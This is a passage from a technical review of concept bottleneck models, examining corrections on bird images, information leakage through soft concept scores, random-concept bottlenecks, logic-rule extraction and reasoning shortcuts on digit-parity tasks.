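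Corrections helped the independent model most, whose final layer had learned from true labels like those the program supplies. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was also partly responsible for the difference, so they trained another joint model whose final layer received probabilities. Corrections then worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. A model that responds well to correction may therefore be a worse choice if nobody will correct it.

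### Corrections that give away the species

Apart from the visibility check, the program ignores the photograph and copies its answers, such as the wing's colour, from the species' row in the table of class-level labels. Each correction therefore reveals something about the species that a person looking at the same bird might not be able to see. After enough corrections, the final layer has most of the row and can identify the species with little information from the photograph.

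A few answers can identify one of 200 species. If each concept group divided the species evenly among four options, four groups could be enough, because 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 is 256. Real groups are less even and overlap, but a few still identify most species. Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the class-level labels alone, without photographs. It was right every time with all 112 concepts, and 84.9% of the time with only seven groups, containing 22 concepts. Since all photographs of a species have the same labels, seven answers are enough to name about 170 of the 200 species.

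By comparison, Saralajew and colleagues reached only 37.5% accuracy using workers' labels for individual photographs, even with all 112 concepts. The simulated expert is therefore far better informed than those workers were.

Some of the program's corrections are also wrong about the bird in the photograph. If the model correctly detects a female's brown crown but the class-level label is "black crown", the program changes it to black. The species prediction may well improve, and the simulation then counts the change as a success even though it made the description false.

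Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Their rule for hidden body parts also removes some of the unfair help. If a duck's legs are under water, the program marks every leg colour as absent instead of supplying the colour. This can even cause errors if the final layer learned to rely on one leg colour being present.

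Corrections also helped in the x-ray experiments, where the concept labels describe each image rather than a whole class. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But radiologists use those same concepts to assign the severity grade, so the link between concepts and answer is unusually direct. The bird simulation is more useful for comparing models that receive the same corrections than for predicting how much a real birdwatcher would help.

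### Fewer concepts, and more information per concept

True concepts from the full set of class-level bird labels are enough for 100% accuracy, so it is also hard to tell from species accuracy whether a model uses anything besides the named concepts. This is easier to tell on PartImageNet, a dataset Alshami and colleagues include, which has only 40 concepts for 158 object classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts gets about 12% of these objects right, and hard CBMs get 9–10%, while the soft models get 71–75%. Nearly all of that difference must come from information that the yes-or-no concepts don't contain.

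Researchers therefore also use a reduced version of the bird task, CUB-Incomplete, which keeps all 200 species but only a quarter of the concept groups. The seven remaining groups are bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. Marcou and colleagues compared a hard CBM with a CEM that passes on a vector of 16 numbers for each concept.

| | All 112 concepts | 22 concepts |
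| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% |

The extra numbers make little difference when the models use all the concepts. With only 22 concepts, the CEM is 17 points ahead, although both models predict the concepts about equally well.

The hard CBM's accuracy of 47.9% is far below the 84.9% that the true concepts would allow, so missing concepts explain only part of its errors. It is also more vulnerable to mistakes in predicting the concepts. If a model predicts each of 22 concepts correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 22 right for only 51% of the photographs. A model with 112 concepts makes more mistakes per bird, but the concepts it predicts correctly can often make up for them.

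The CEM's vectors can carry information about the concepts that a hard CBM has to discard, such as that a bill is slightly hooked or that the evidence is weak. This could explain some of the CEM's advantage, but the intervention results show that it doesn't explain all of it. Marcou and colleagues also tested their own design, which adds 20 unnamed yes-or-no units to the concepts and updates them when someone corrects a related concept. With all 22 concepts corrected, this design's accuracy exceeded 90%, and the CEM did at least as well. Since the true concepts alone support only 84.9%, both models must still be using other information from the photograph. In the CEM, a correction selects the "present" or "absent" vector, but the numbers in that vector still vary from one photograph to the next.

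Some researchers call such extra information benign if corrections still improve the answer. Marcou and colleagues found that whether they do depends on training. When they increased the unnamed units from 20 to 500 in a version not trained specifically for interventions, correcting the concepts left species accuracy almost unchanged. Corrections worked again when they added a training penalty for predicting the wrong species after full correction. The models predicted the named concepts about equally well with and without the penalty, so a user could not have told from concept accuracy that corrections had almost no effect. Training also partly prepared the CEM for the test, because Marcou and colleagues replaced a random quarter of its concepts with true values.

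### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

A birdwatcher would probably check only two or three concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when only some concepts are corrected. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average loss on the final label.

The proof uses an artificial case that translates easily to birds. Suppose the species depends on a striped chest, which is a named concept, and a hooked bill, which isn't. The model has a side channel that records whether the bill's value differs from the model's chest score. The final layer recovers the bill's value by comparing the side channel with the chest score.

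Suppose a bird has a striped chest and a straight bill, and the model misses the stripes. The chest score and the bill's value are both 0, so the side channel records "same", and the final layer gets the chest wrong and the bill right. When a person corrects the chest to 1, the side channel still records "same", so the final layer now wrongly treats the bill as hooked. If the bill matters more than the chest, the correction makes the answer worse, and Verghese and colleagues prove that there is no general limit to how much worse it can get.

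An intervention can also do harm in a model without a side channel. If two attributes nearly always occur together, correcting only one can give the final layer a combination that never appeared in training.

To find out how often this happens with birds, Verghese and colleagues chose 80 different sets of 50 from CUB's 312 original attributes, using the per-image labels. For each set, they trained models with a side channel of 32 numbers, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by an average of 0.0198. With an added penalty for errors at that point, full correction instead lowered the loss by an average of 0.0019. Even then, in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. A second penalty, for any single correction that raises the loss, reduced that share to 51.4%. Harm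 was more common for sets of attributes that revealed less about the species.

The 91.2% overstates the harm, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful. The largest average rise was 0.0054, which would reduce a 70% probability for the right species to 69.6%. These are averages over all the test photographs, so the rise for a particular photograph could be much larger.

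Correcting all 50 concepts raised accuracy only slightly, whereas the models of Marcou and colleagues gained more than 20 points on CUB-Incomplete from correcting 22. Class-level answers probably explain part of this difference, but the two studies also used different image networks, concepts and side channels. Each per-image label is also one worker's judgement, so some of the "corrections" must have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

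### Bottlenecks made of random words

If a model's accuracy depends on the meaning of its concepts, replacing them with nonsense should lower that accuracy. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yan and colleagues in which random words did about as well as real concepts. Such tests are possible because many newer models don't use human concept labels. A language model typically proposes the concepts, and another program, which can take any list of words, estimates how well each phrase fits each photograph.

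A long enough list can work for purely mathematical reasons, as *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves. Suppose an image network summarises a photograph as a list z of d numbers, and an ordinary classifier gives a species the score w·z + b. Replace the concepts with k random weighted sums of those numbers, written Wz. A final layer with weights v then computes

v·(Wz) = (Wᵀv)·z.

The concept-based model matches the ordinary classifier if Wᵀv = w. When k is at least d, a random W almost always allows an exact solution. With fewer concepts, the average squared error falls linearly as k grows. The concepts don't have to be trained or meaningful, because the final layer can undo the mixing. This is a practical concern for birds because ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers per photograph (d = 512), and one of the models that De Santis and colleagues tested has 535 concepts (k = 535).

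*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) confirms the effect on CUB. It tested models that add a concept layer to an already trained network, and replaced the concepts with random projections. As the number of projections grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. With shorter concept lists, by contrast, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* found that several models did worse on the birds than their original papers had reported. It notes that the original evaluations used up to ten thousand concepts, and suggests that a large vocabulary preserves information about the species even when the concepts are meaningless.

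Tapli and colleagues trace the problem to the use of two linear layers in a row, which are equivalent to a single one. Their linear models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images, whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When they added a non-linear step before the concepts, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. They didn't run this test on birds.

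De Santis and colleagues tested random words on birds and limited how many concepts the model could use. They multiplied each concept's score by its weight, then counted how many of the largest contributions it took to cover 95% of the total. A low count makes it harder for the final layer to reconstruct the original features from many meaningless scores.

One model, VLG-CBM, came close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy with random words even under this limit, using only one or two concepts per prediction. This was because of how it labels its training images. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular species, and an object detector searches for the concept only in photographs of those species. If the detector marks a nonsense word as present in some photographs of one species and never checks the others, learning to predict the word is nearly the same as learning to recognize the species.

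De Santis and colleagues then had the detector check every photograph for every concept. Accuracy fell for both real and random words, though real words did slightly better when the model could use only a few. They also tested their own model, whose concepts come from patterns the image network already learned. With real concepts and a limit of about five per prediction, it reached 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary classifier, and was clearly more accurate than with random words. With ten or more concepts per prediction, random words did about as well. A claim that a bird model's concepts matter for its accuracy is therefore much stronger if the model uses few of them and is more accurate with them than with a random list of the same length.

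The random-word test doesn't apply directly to the models of Koh and colleagues, because their training never uses the concept names and renaming "black wing" would change nothing. An equivalent test would replace each species' real attributes with a random set of 112 yes-or-no answers. A network that can recognise the species could probably learn those answers too. It would then score well on both task and concept accuracy, even though its concepts describe nothing in the photographs.

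## Rules extracted from digit-parity models, and what the parity label can determine

Barbiero and colleagues compared the known parity rule with formulas from logic-explained networks, which predict a label from concepts and also produce a logical formula for each class. This comparison is limited as a test because a huge number of different rules agree on all ten digits. If a model learns from parity labels alone, its concepts may not match their names even when its rule is correct.

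### From weights to a formula

A formula can reveal that a model gives correct answers for a bad reason. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model whose formula for "wolf" is "snow and tree", which points to a bias in the training photographs. Researchers can also use a formula as a classifier on new data and count its mistakes.

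The version tested on digits and birds, the entropy-based network, has a special first layer that makes the concepts compete. For each class, the layer works as follows:

1. Add up the absolute values of the weights that leave concept j. This sum, γ_j, is a rough measure of the concept's influence.
2. Turn the sums into shares that add up to 1, using α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ exp(γ_l/τ), where the sum runs over all concepts l. The temperature τ controls the competition. At a low temperature, the strongest concept takes nearly everything.
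3. Divide each share by the largest one, so that the strongest concept has a relevance of 1.
4. Multiply each concept score by its relevance and pass the results to an ordinary linear layer, followed by the rest of the network.

Training adds a penalty λ·H(α) for each class, where H(α) = −Σ α_j log α_j is the entropy of the shares. The entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal, so the penalty pushes the network to rely on few concepts.

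After training, a program assembles the formula for a class:

1. Keep the concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, and round their scores to yes or no.
2. Run a dataset through the network and list each example's rounded concepts next to the network's answer.
3. For each pattern of concepts that the network assigns to the class, join the present concepts and the negated absent ones with AND.
4. Starting with the patterns that cover the most examples, join them with OR for as long as this improves accuracy on validation data.

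The result is in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. For example, "exactly one of x and y" becomes "(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)".

The formula only approximates the network. It omits a concept with a relevance of 0.4, although the network still receives 40% of that concept's score. Rounding also removes the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.9. Researchers therefore need to check how often the formula and the network agree.

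### Results on digits and birds

For the digits, Barbiero and colleagues trained an image network to predict the ten digit concepts and an entropy-based network to predict odd or even from those concepts. For the birds, they used 108 class-level concepts and 200 species. They averaged six metrics over five splits of the data.

| Metric | Meaning | Digits | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model accuracy | Share of test examples the network classifies correctly | 99.8% | 93.0% |
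| Explanation accuracy | How well the formulas alone classify (F1 score, averaged over classes) | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Fidelity | Agreement between the formulas and the network | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Complexity | Number of terms in a formula | 50 | 3.7 |
| Extraction time | Time to train the network and extract the formulas | 138 s | 172 s |
| Consistency | How often the same concepts recur in the formulas from the five runs | 100% | 35.5% |

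The digit formula is accurate but long. For "even", it has five parts of ten terms each, one part for each even digit. The first part is "zero and not one and not two", and so on up to "not nine". Barbiero and colleagues say a layperson can handle about nine terms at most.

Standard simplification doesn't help, because it merges two parts only when they differ in a single concept. For example, it reduces "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose". The parts for zero and two differ in two concepts, as does every other pair.

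The entropy layer could have dropped the five even concepts from the formula, because a digit is even if none of the five odd concepts is present. The settings probably explain why it kept all ten. The relevance of concept j equals exp(−(γ_max − γ_j)/τ), where γ_max is the largest of the sums, so a concept survives if its sum is within 0.69τ of the largest. That margin is about 3.5 on the digits, where τ = 5, and about 0.5 on the birds, where τ = 0.7. The entropy penalty was also a thousand times weaker on the digits. Barbiero and colleagues chose these settings to maximise the accuracy of the model and its formulas, so they had no reason to prefer short formulas. Perfect consistency also means little here, because a formula that always contains all ten concepts can't vary in which ones it uses.

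Fidelity was more informative for an earlier design, the ψ network. It classified 99.8% of the digits correctly, but its formulas agreed with its answers only 66% of the time, a mismatch that task accuracy alone would not reveal. One part of its formula for "even" requires the image to be a zero, three, four, six and nine at once, which no digit satisfies.

The bird formulas are short enough to read, but they don't describe the birds very well. The formula for the black-billed cuckoo is "grey legs and brown crown", which omits the bill. Because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, a formula only has to separate one species' labels from those of the other 199. Several short combinations can often do that, which would explain why the chosen concepts changed so much between runs.

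The bird figures for fidelity and model accuracy need careful interpretation. Each species makes up about 0.5% of the photographs, so if fidelity counts each formula's output on every photograph, a formula that always outputs "no" would score about 99.5%. Explanation accuracy is harder to inflate this way. The model accuracy of 93.0% is more than ten points above that of Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier, even though Barbiero and colleagues used a smaller image network and trained it from scratch. Their evaluation may have been easier in some way, so the figure is useful mainly for comparing methods within their paper.

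### Many rules fit ten digits

The expected rule is

even = zero OR two OR four OR six OR eight.

Here is another:

even = NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine.

Exactly one concept is true of each digit. For a four, the expected rule outputs "even" because "four" is present, and the alternative outputs "even" because all five odd concepts are absent. For a seven, both output "not even". The same holds for the other eight digits, so the two rules agree on all ten valid concept patterns. However, they use different concepts, and they disagree on patterns that no real digit produces, such as all ten concepts absent.

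Barbiero and colleagues report that their method was the only one to match the correct rule, which they write with exclusive OR. A chain of exclusive ORs is true if an odd number of its members are true, so this is a third rule. The 50-term formula is a fourth. The table shows when each rule outputs "even".

| Concepts present | At least one even digit (expected rule) | An odd number of even digits (exclusive OR) | One even digit and nothing else (extracted formula) | No odd digit (alternative rule) |
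| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seven | No | No | No | No |
| None | No | No | No | Yes |
| Four and six | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Four and nine | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible patterns, of which only ten are valid. A rule can assign either parity to each of the other 1,014, so 2^1014 rules, or about 10^305, classify every digit correctly. Perfect explanation accuracy therefore can't distinguish them. Preferring the shortest formula doesn't distinguish the expected rule from the alternative either, since both have five terms.

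Invalid patterns can occur in practice. An illegible digit may leave every concept score below 0.5. Interventions can also produce invalid patterns. If a model mistakes a four for a nine, and a person marks "four" as present without removing "nine", the expected rule gives "even" and the alternative doesn't. The extracted formula for "even" rejects this pattern. The formula for "odd" also rejects it, because that formula requires "not four".

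The extraction method lists only patterns that occur in the data. A researcher could find out how a network treats invalid patterns by feeding all 1,024 possible patterns to its final part, which doesn't need images. Even this test would cover only yes-or-no inputs, and graded scores can leak other information.

### What parity labels alone leave open

Barbiero and colleagues trained their digit concepts on digit labels. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, often leave concept labels out. They give the model a rule and the final labels, and expect it to learn the concepts from those. This can produce a reasoning shortcut, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines as a case where a model predicts the labels accurately, in line with the rule, but gets the concepts wrong.

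Suppose a model has the correct parity rule but calls every two a "four" and every four a "two". It gets the parity of every image right, so training on parity gives it no reason to change. More generally, it can shuffle the names of the five even digits in 5! = 120 ways, and do the same with the five odd ones. That makes

5! × 5! = 14,400

ways to name the digits that preserve every parity label, and only one of them is correct. On average, these namings get two of the ten digits right, and 1,936 of them get none right.

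*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives general formulas for such counts. If the model may also merge digits, for instance by calling every even digit "zero", each digit can take any of five names, and the count rises to 5^10, or 9,765,625. Requiring the model to reconstruct the input from its concepts prevents merging but still allows swaps. In the paper's small experiment on the parity of three bits, the model learned wrong concepts with and without this requirement.

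Concept labels reduce the count only slowly. The table applies the formulas to the digits, assuming that a model gives all images of the same digit the same name.

| Digits with concept labels | Possible namings, no merging | Possible namings, merging allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14,400 | 9,765,625 |
| One even, one odd | 576 | 390,625 |
| Three even, three odd | 4 | 625 |
| Four even, four odd | 1 | 25 |
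| All ten | 1 | 1 |

The number of labelled images can still be small. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes using one per digit. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that, without any labelled images, a model should spread its probability evenly over the concepts that the data can't distinguish. For an even digit, that would mean 20% each for zero, two, four, six and eight.

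Despite its name, MNIST-EvenOdd requires the model to add two digits, not classify their parity. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, explain that each pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones, and that the label is their sum. For example, the label for a six and an eight is 14.

Sums reveal much more about the digits than parity does. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, used a logic solver to list the wrong namings that fit MNIST-EvenOdd. They found 35, or only one if the model must use each name exactly once. Fixing the names of two digits removed them all. They also prove that if swapping two names leaves every label correct, the labels can't determine the concepts. The digit-parity task fails this test because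 swapping "two" and "four" doesn't change any parity label. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the labels determine the concepts, because rotating three or more names may still preserve the labels.

### An experiment with two digits

The counts show which mistakes are possible, but not whether models make them. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, tested this by training models on 42,000 pairs of digits, labelled only with whether the sum was odd or even. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on the sum itself. They matched each learned concept to the digit it fitted best before scoring the concepts, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows four of their six main models.

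| Model | Rule | Label accuracy, parity of sum | Digits identified, parity of sum | Digits identified, sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | Given | 99% | 47% | 99% |
| CBM without concept labels | Learned | 90% | 21% | 99% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 94% | 20% | 98% |
| Self-explaining neural network | Learned | 99% | 53% | 84% |

The other two models identified 22% and 28% of the digits when trained on parity. The same designs did far better with sums, so the low figures come mainly from the parity label, not from difficulty reading handwriting. Even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start, identified fewer than half of the digits.

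A model that used one name for all even digits and another for all odd digits would score about 20%, because each name would be right for one digit in five. Bortolotti and colleagues also measured the merging of digits directly, and their result for Deep Symbolic Learning fits a model that uses only two of the ten names. Such a model has learned parity and nothing more about the digits. It would still reach a concept accuracy of 84% if scored on ten separate yes-or-no concepts, since most of the labels are "absent".

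*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) found that concepts learned through a shortcut on one addition task failed on other arithmetic, such as multiplying the same digits. Bortolotti and colleagues produced a similar failure without changing the task, by removing every pair with an even first digit and an odd second digit from the training data and then testing a CBM on those pairs. A model can fit the remaining pairs by coding odd as 1 and even as 0 and subtracting the second code from the first. This gives 1 for an odd sum and 0 for an even one, but it gives −1 on the missing pairs.

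The CBM's F1 score for the parity of the sum was 0.99 on the kinds of pair seen in training and 0.01 on the missing kind. Training with concept labels for every digit raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40, presumably because the final layer had still never received an even digit followed by an odd one. That score reached 0.97 only when Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the final layer on true digits and the correct answers.

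## Controlled experiments on digits: information that passes through irrelevant concepts

Training a model only on parity labels does little to give its concepts the right meanings. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that adding concept labels isn't enough to fix this. In their main experiment, every concept label is correct and the network that predicts the concepts never sees a parity label.

### Two concepts that are never true

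Mahinpei and colleagues removed all fours and fives from both the training and the test images, so neither of the model's two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", is ever present. Since odd and even digits are balanced, the expected accuracy for predicting parity from these concepts is 50%.

The concept network had two hidden layers of 128 units and used a sigmoid function to turn each of its two outputs into a probability. The label predictor had two hidden layers of the same size and received only those two probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the two parts sequentially, and the resulting model labeled 69% of the test images correctly.

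Earlier work attributed leakage to joint training, but joint training can't be the cause here because the concept network's only task was to output two low numbers.

Concept accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because a model whose scores all stay below 0.5 gets every concept label right. Its explanation is always "not a four and not a five", for both odd and even digits, so the explanation can't determine the answer.

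### How a score near zero carries information

An invented example with one dimension shows what happens. Suppose a single number x summarises each image, and x is 1 for every even digit and 3 for every odd one. The concept "is a four" is absent from every image, so the network only has to learn to give low probabilities. Suppose it learns

p = σ(x − 6), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The probability p reaches 0.5 at x = 6. This point is the decision surface between "absent" and "present", and every image lies on the "absent" side.

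| Digits | x | Distance from the surface | Soft score p | Hard score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 1 | 5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Odd | 3 | 3 | 0.047 | 0 |

A label predictor that outputs "odd" whenever p is above 0.018 is always right. It could also recover x exactly, because log(p / (1 − p)) = x − 6. With hard scores, its input is zero for every image, so it cannot distinguish odd from even.

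A real network represents an image with many internal values, z. If its last layer computes w·z + b, the soft score is σ(w·z + b), and w·z + b is proportional to the distance between z and the decision surface. The score therefore preserves the image's position perpendicular to the surface and discards its position along the surface. Each soft concept passes on one such measurement, whether or not it is related to the concept's name.

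Mahinpei and colleagues checked whether these measurements could reveal parity. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. This position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a four" scores and −0.67 with the "is a five" scores, so both sets of scores carried imprecise information about a number that helps predict parity.

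### The best accuracy that the true concepts allow

The known parity rule also gives an exact expectation for other versions of the task. Suppose all ten digits are present in equal numbers and the concepts are still "is a four" and "is a five". A classifier that receives the true concepts can get every four and every five right. Both concepts are absent from the other eight digits, half of which are even, so it can only guess. Its best accuracy is

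0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

The accuracy ceiling depends on which digits the concepts name. With "is a two" and "is a four", it would be 70%, because the classifier could get both of those digits right and predict "odd" for the other eight, five of which are odd.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this kind of ceiling to define leakage:

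Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0),

where A_model is the model's task accuracy and A_best is the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the true concepts. In the missing-digits experiment, Λ is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points.

They adapted the definition from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), which compares log-likelihoods instead of accuracies. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the right answer, so comparing log-likelihoods can also detect leakage that makes a predictor more confident in its correct answers without changing any of them.

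Kalampalikis and colleagues applied their definition of leakage to small images of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". The true concepts don't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt, and they allow at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary soft CBM reached 91%, so its leakage was 31 points. When the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell towards 60%. A perfect correction would also lower accuracy in the digit example, because it would replace both 0.007 and 0.047 with 0.

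The measure can miss leakage because mistakes in predicting the concepts lower accuracy while leakage raises it. A model with 57% accuracy and a ceiling of 60% gets a leakage score of zero, even if it would have reached only 50% without leaked information. The score is also always zero if the true concepts completely determine the answer, as the full set of class-level bird labels does.

### A repeat of the experiment and a proposed remedy

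Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* and looked for a way to stop the leak. They say the original experiment removed threes and fours and used networks with one hidden layer, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues removed fours and fives and used two hidden layers. The mix-up doesn't change the expected accuracy, because either pair contains one odd and one even digit, but it means the new experiment isn't an exact replication.

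The new experiment also used a simpler label predictor. For each test image, it finds the three training images with the most similar concept scores and predicts the parity that most of them share. This avoids having to check whether a second neural network has trained properly. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Concept scores | Named digits removed | All ten digits present |
| --- | --- | --- |
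| Ceiling from true concepts | 50% | 60% |
| Hard | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Soft | 67.3% | 64.2% |
| Dropout, averaging hard scores | 50.2% | 59.8% |
| Dropout, averaging soft scores | 64.9% | 62.7% |

The hard scores match the calculated ceilings almost exactly. With the named digits removed, the soft scores ranged from 65.2% to 71.3% across individual runs, so the original 69% looks typical.

The leak is much smaller when the named digits are present, at about 4 points instead of 17. If the model gets all the named digits right, they account for 20 of its 64.2 points, so it is right for only about 55% of the other digits. This may be because a concept network trained on real examples of the named digits learns mainly what distinguishes them, and pushes the scores of all the others close to zero.

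Rounding stops this leak but also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the concept is ambiguous for only one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept is legitimate evidence for that class. A model with hard scores reached only 52% because rounding removed that evidence.

Their remedy uses dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Researchers normally use it only during training, but Lockhart and colleagues keep it on afterwards:

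1. Run the same image through the concept network several times, with different units switched off each time.
2. Round each concept score to yes or no.
3. Pass on the average of these answers.

An image far from the decision surface gets "absent" every time, whatever its exact distance. An image close to the surface gets a mixture of answers, so the label predictor still receives information about the concept's uncertainty. On the ambiguous data, this raised accuracy from 52% to 95%. Averaging the scores without rounding them first let information about the digits leak again.

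The parity test is weak evidence that the remedy is better than plain rounding, since the two gave nearly the same accuracy. The averaged answers could also leak information in principle, because near the surface the share of "present" answers still depends on an image's distance from it, even if that distance has nothing to do with the concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues are less inclined to drop soft scores, because a gap between soft and hard accuracy can be a sign that the concepts need improvement. In their invented example, grapefruit sell if they are acidic and apples sell if they are small. About half of each fruit sells, so the concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales. Replacing them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" allows perfect prediction.

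### Concepts drawn at random

Fours and fives are digits, so they have some connection to parity. To test whether that connection matters, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with random ones. They used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, with 500 images of each for training and 500 for testing. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted brightness of the pixels, and marked the concept as present if the total fell below a random threshold. Each concept therefore corresponds to a random hyperplane that divides the set of images in two.

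They then compared label predictors given the true yes-or-no concept labels with ones given a concept network's soft scores. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
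| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 meaningless concepts, the soft scores came within seven points of that.

Mahinpei and colleagues also note that the hard scores rise well above 50%, and conclude that even hard concepts can carry more information than intended. However, these concepts are probably less random than they seem. Because all the weights are positive, each total mostly measures how much ink the digit contains, and zeros and sixes usually take more ink than ones and sevens. A single threshold on the amount of ink would then predict parity better than chance, and many thresholds together would measure the amount more precisely. This would also explain why hard accuracy barely rises beyond 50 concepts. The results could be quite different with four other digits, or with a mixture of positive and negative weights.

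Kalampalikis and colleagues don't count hard accuracy as leakage, because it comes from the true labels. They count only the difference between soft and hard accuracy, which is an estimate because the trained label predictors may not reach the best possible accuracy.

### Spare units and concept whitening

Leakage might stop if the model had somewhere else to put the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. They gave the model labels for only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they settle the answer, and when they disagree, the answer depends on the hidden concept. The best possible accuracy from the two known concepts is therefore 75%. (The paper puts it at about 83%, but its own classifier reached 75%.)

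A jointly trained CBM with just two concept units exceeded 90%. When a third, unlabeled unit was added, it didn't reliably learn the hidden concept, and the two named units still leaked information about it, though somewhat less than before.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested another possible remedy, concept whitening, on digits. This method adds a layer that removes correlations between a network's units and then rotates them so that each named concept lines up with one unit. The task was to decide whether a digit is less than four, using only the digits 1 to 6 to balance the two answers. They aligned two of the network's eight final units with "is a one" and "is a two" but left out "is a three".

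Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so the researchers examined a run that aligned both. It passed the three standard checks for whitening: the units were less correlated, each named unit separated its concept from the rest, and examples of different concepts had less similar representations inside the network. But each unit is a grid of values covering the image, and the separation check reduces that grid to a single number. A small network trained on the whole grid from any single unit could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

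This result is weaker than it sounds, because always answering "absent" is right 83% of the time if the six digits are equally common. The final layer of this model also received only one averaged number per unit, so the test shows what information the grids contain but not whether the model used it. Still, it shows that a unit can pass the checks while containing plenty of information about other concepts, which would matter in any model whose later layers read the whole grid.

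The final layer also misleadingly gave "is a one" a weight of 0.874 and "is a two" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally. A user reading the weights would conclude that twos hardly affect the model's output. Leakage could explain the difference in weights, but so could the six unnamed units, any of which might have detected twos.

### Refusing to answer about unfamiliar digits

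In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) describe their parity test as a replication, but it reverses part of the original design. They trained the concepts only on fours and fives, then used a linear classifier to tell odd from even among the other eight digits. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so chance accuracy gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. An ordinary CBM had a leakage of about 28%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. The original experiment's 69% accuracy would be a leakage of 38%.

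They interpret leakage as a form of domain shift, where the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. A network trained only on fours and fives still has to give an eight some score, and that score can carry information about the eight. Their model therefore rejects any image that is too far from the typical examples it learned or that it can't reconstruct accurately, and answers at random for rejected images.

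This reduced leakage to about 2%, but mainly because the model rejected about 85% of the test images. Rejected images get random answers, which have no leakage on average, so the whole 2% must come from the 15% of images the model accepted. Leakage among those images was therefore about 13%. Without the rejection step, leakage was about 30%, so the concept scores themselves leaked no less than those of an ordinary CBM.

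Domain shift can't explain the leakage in the original experiment, because neither the training nor the test images included fours or fives. A system that rejects unfamiliar images would presumably accept most of those test images, so the leakage would remain. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* attributes leakage, with or without domain shift, to concept scores that respond to things other than the named concept, and disputes that soft scores are the root cause.

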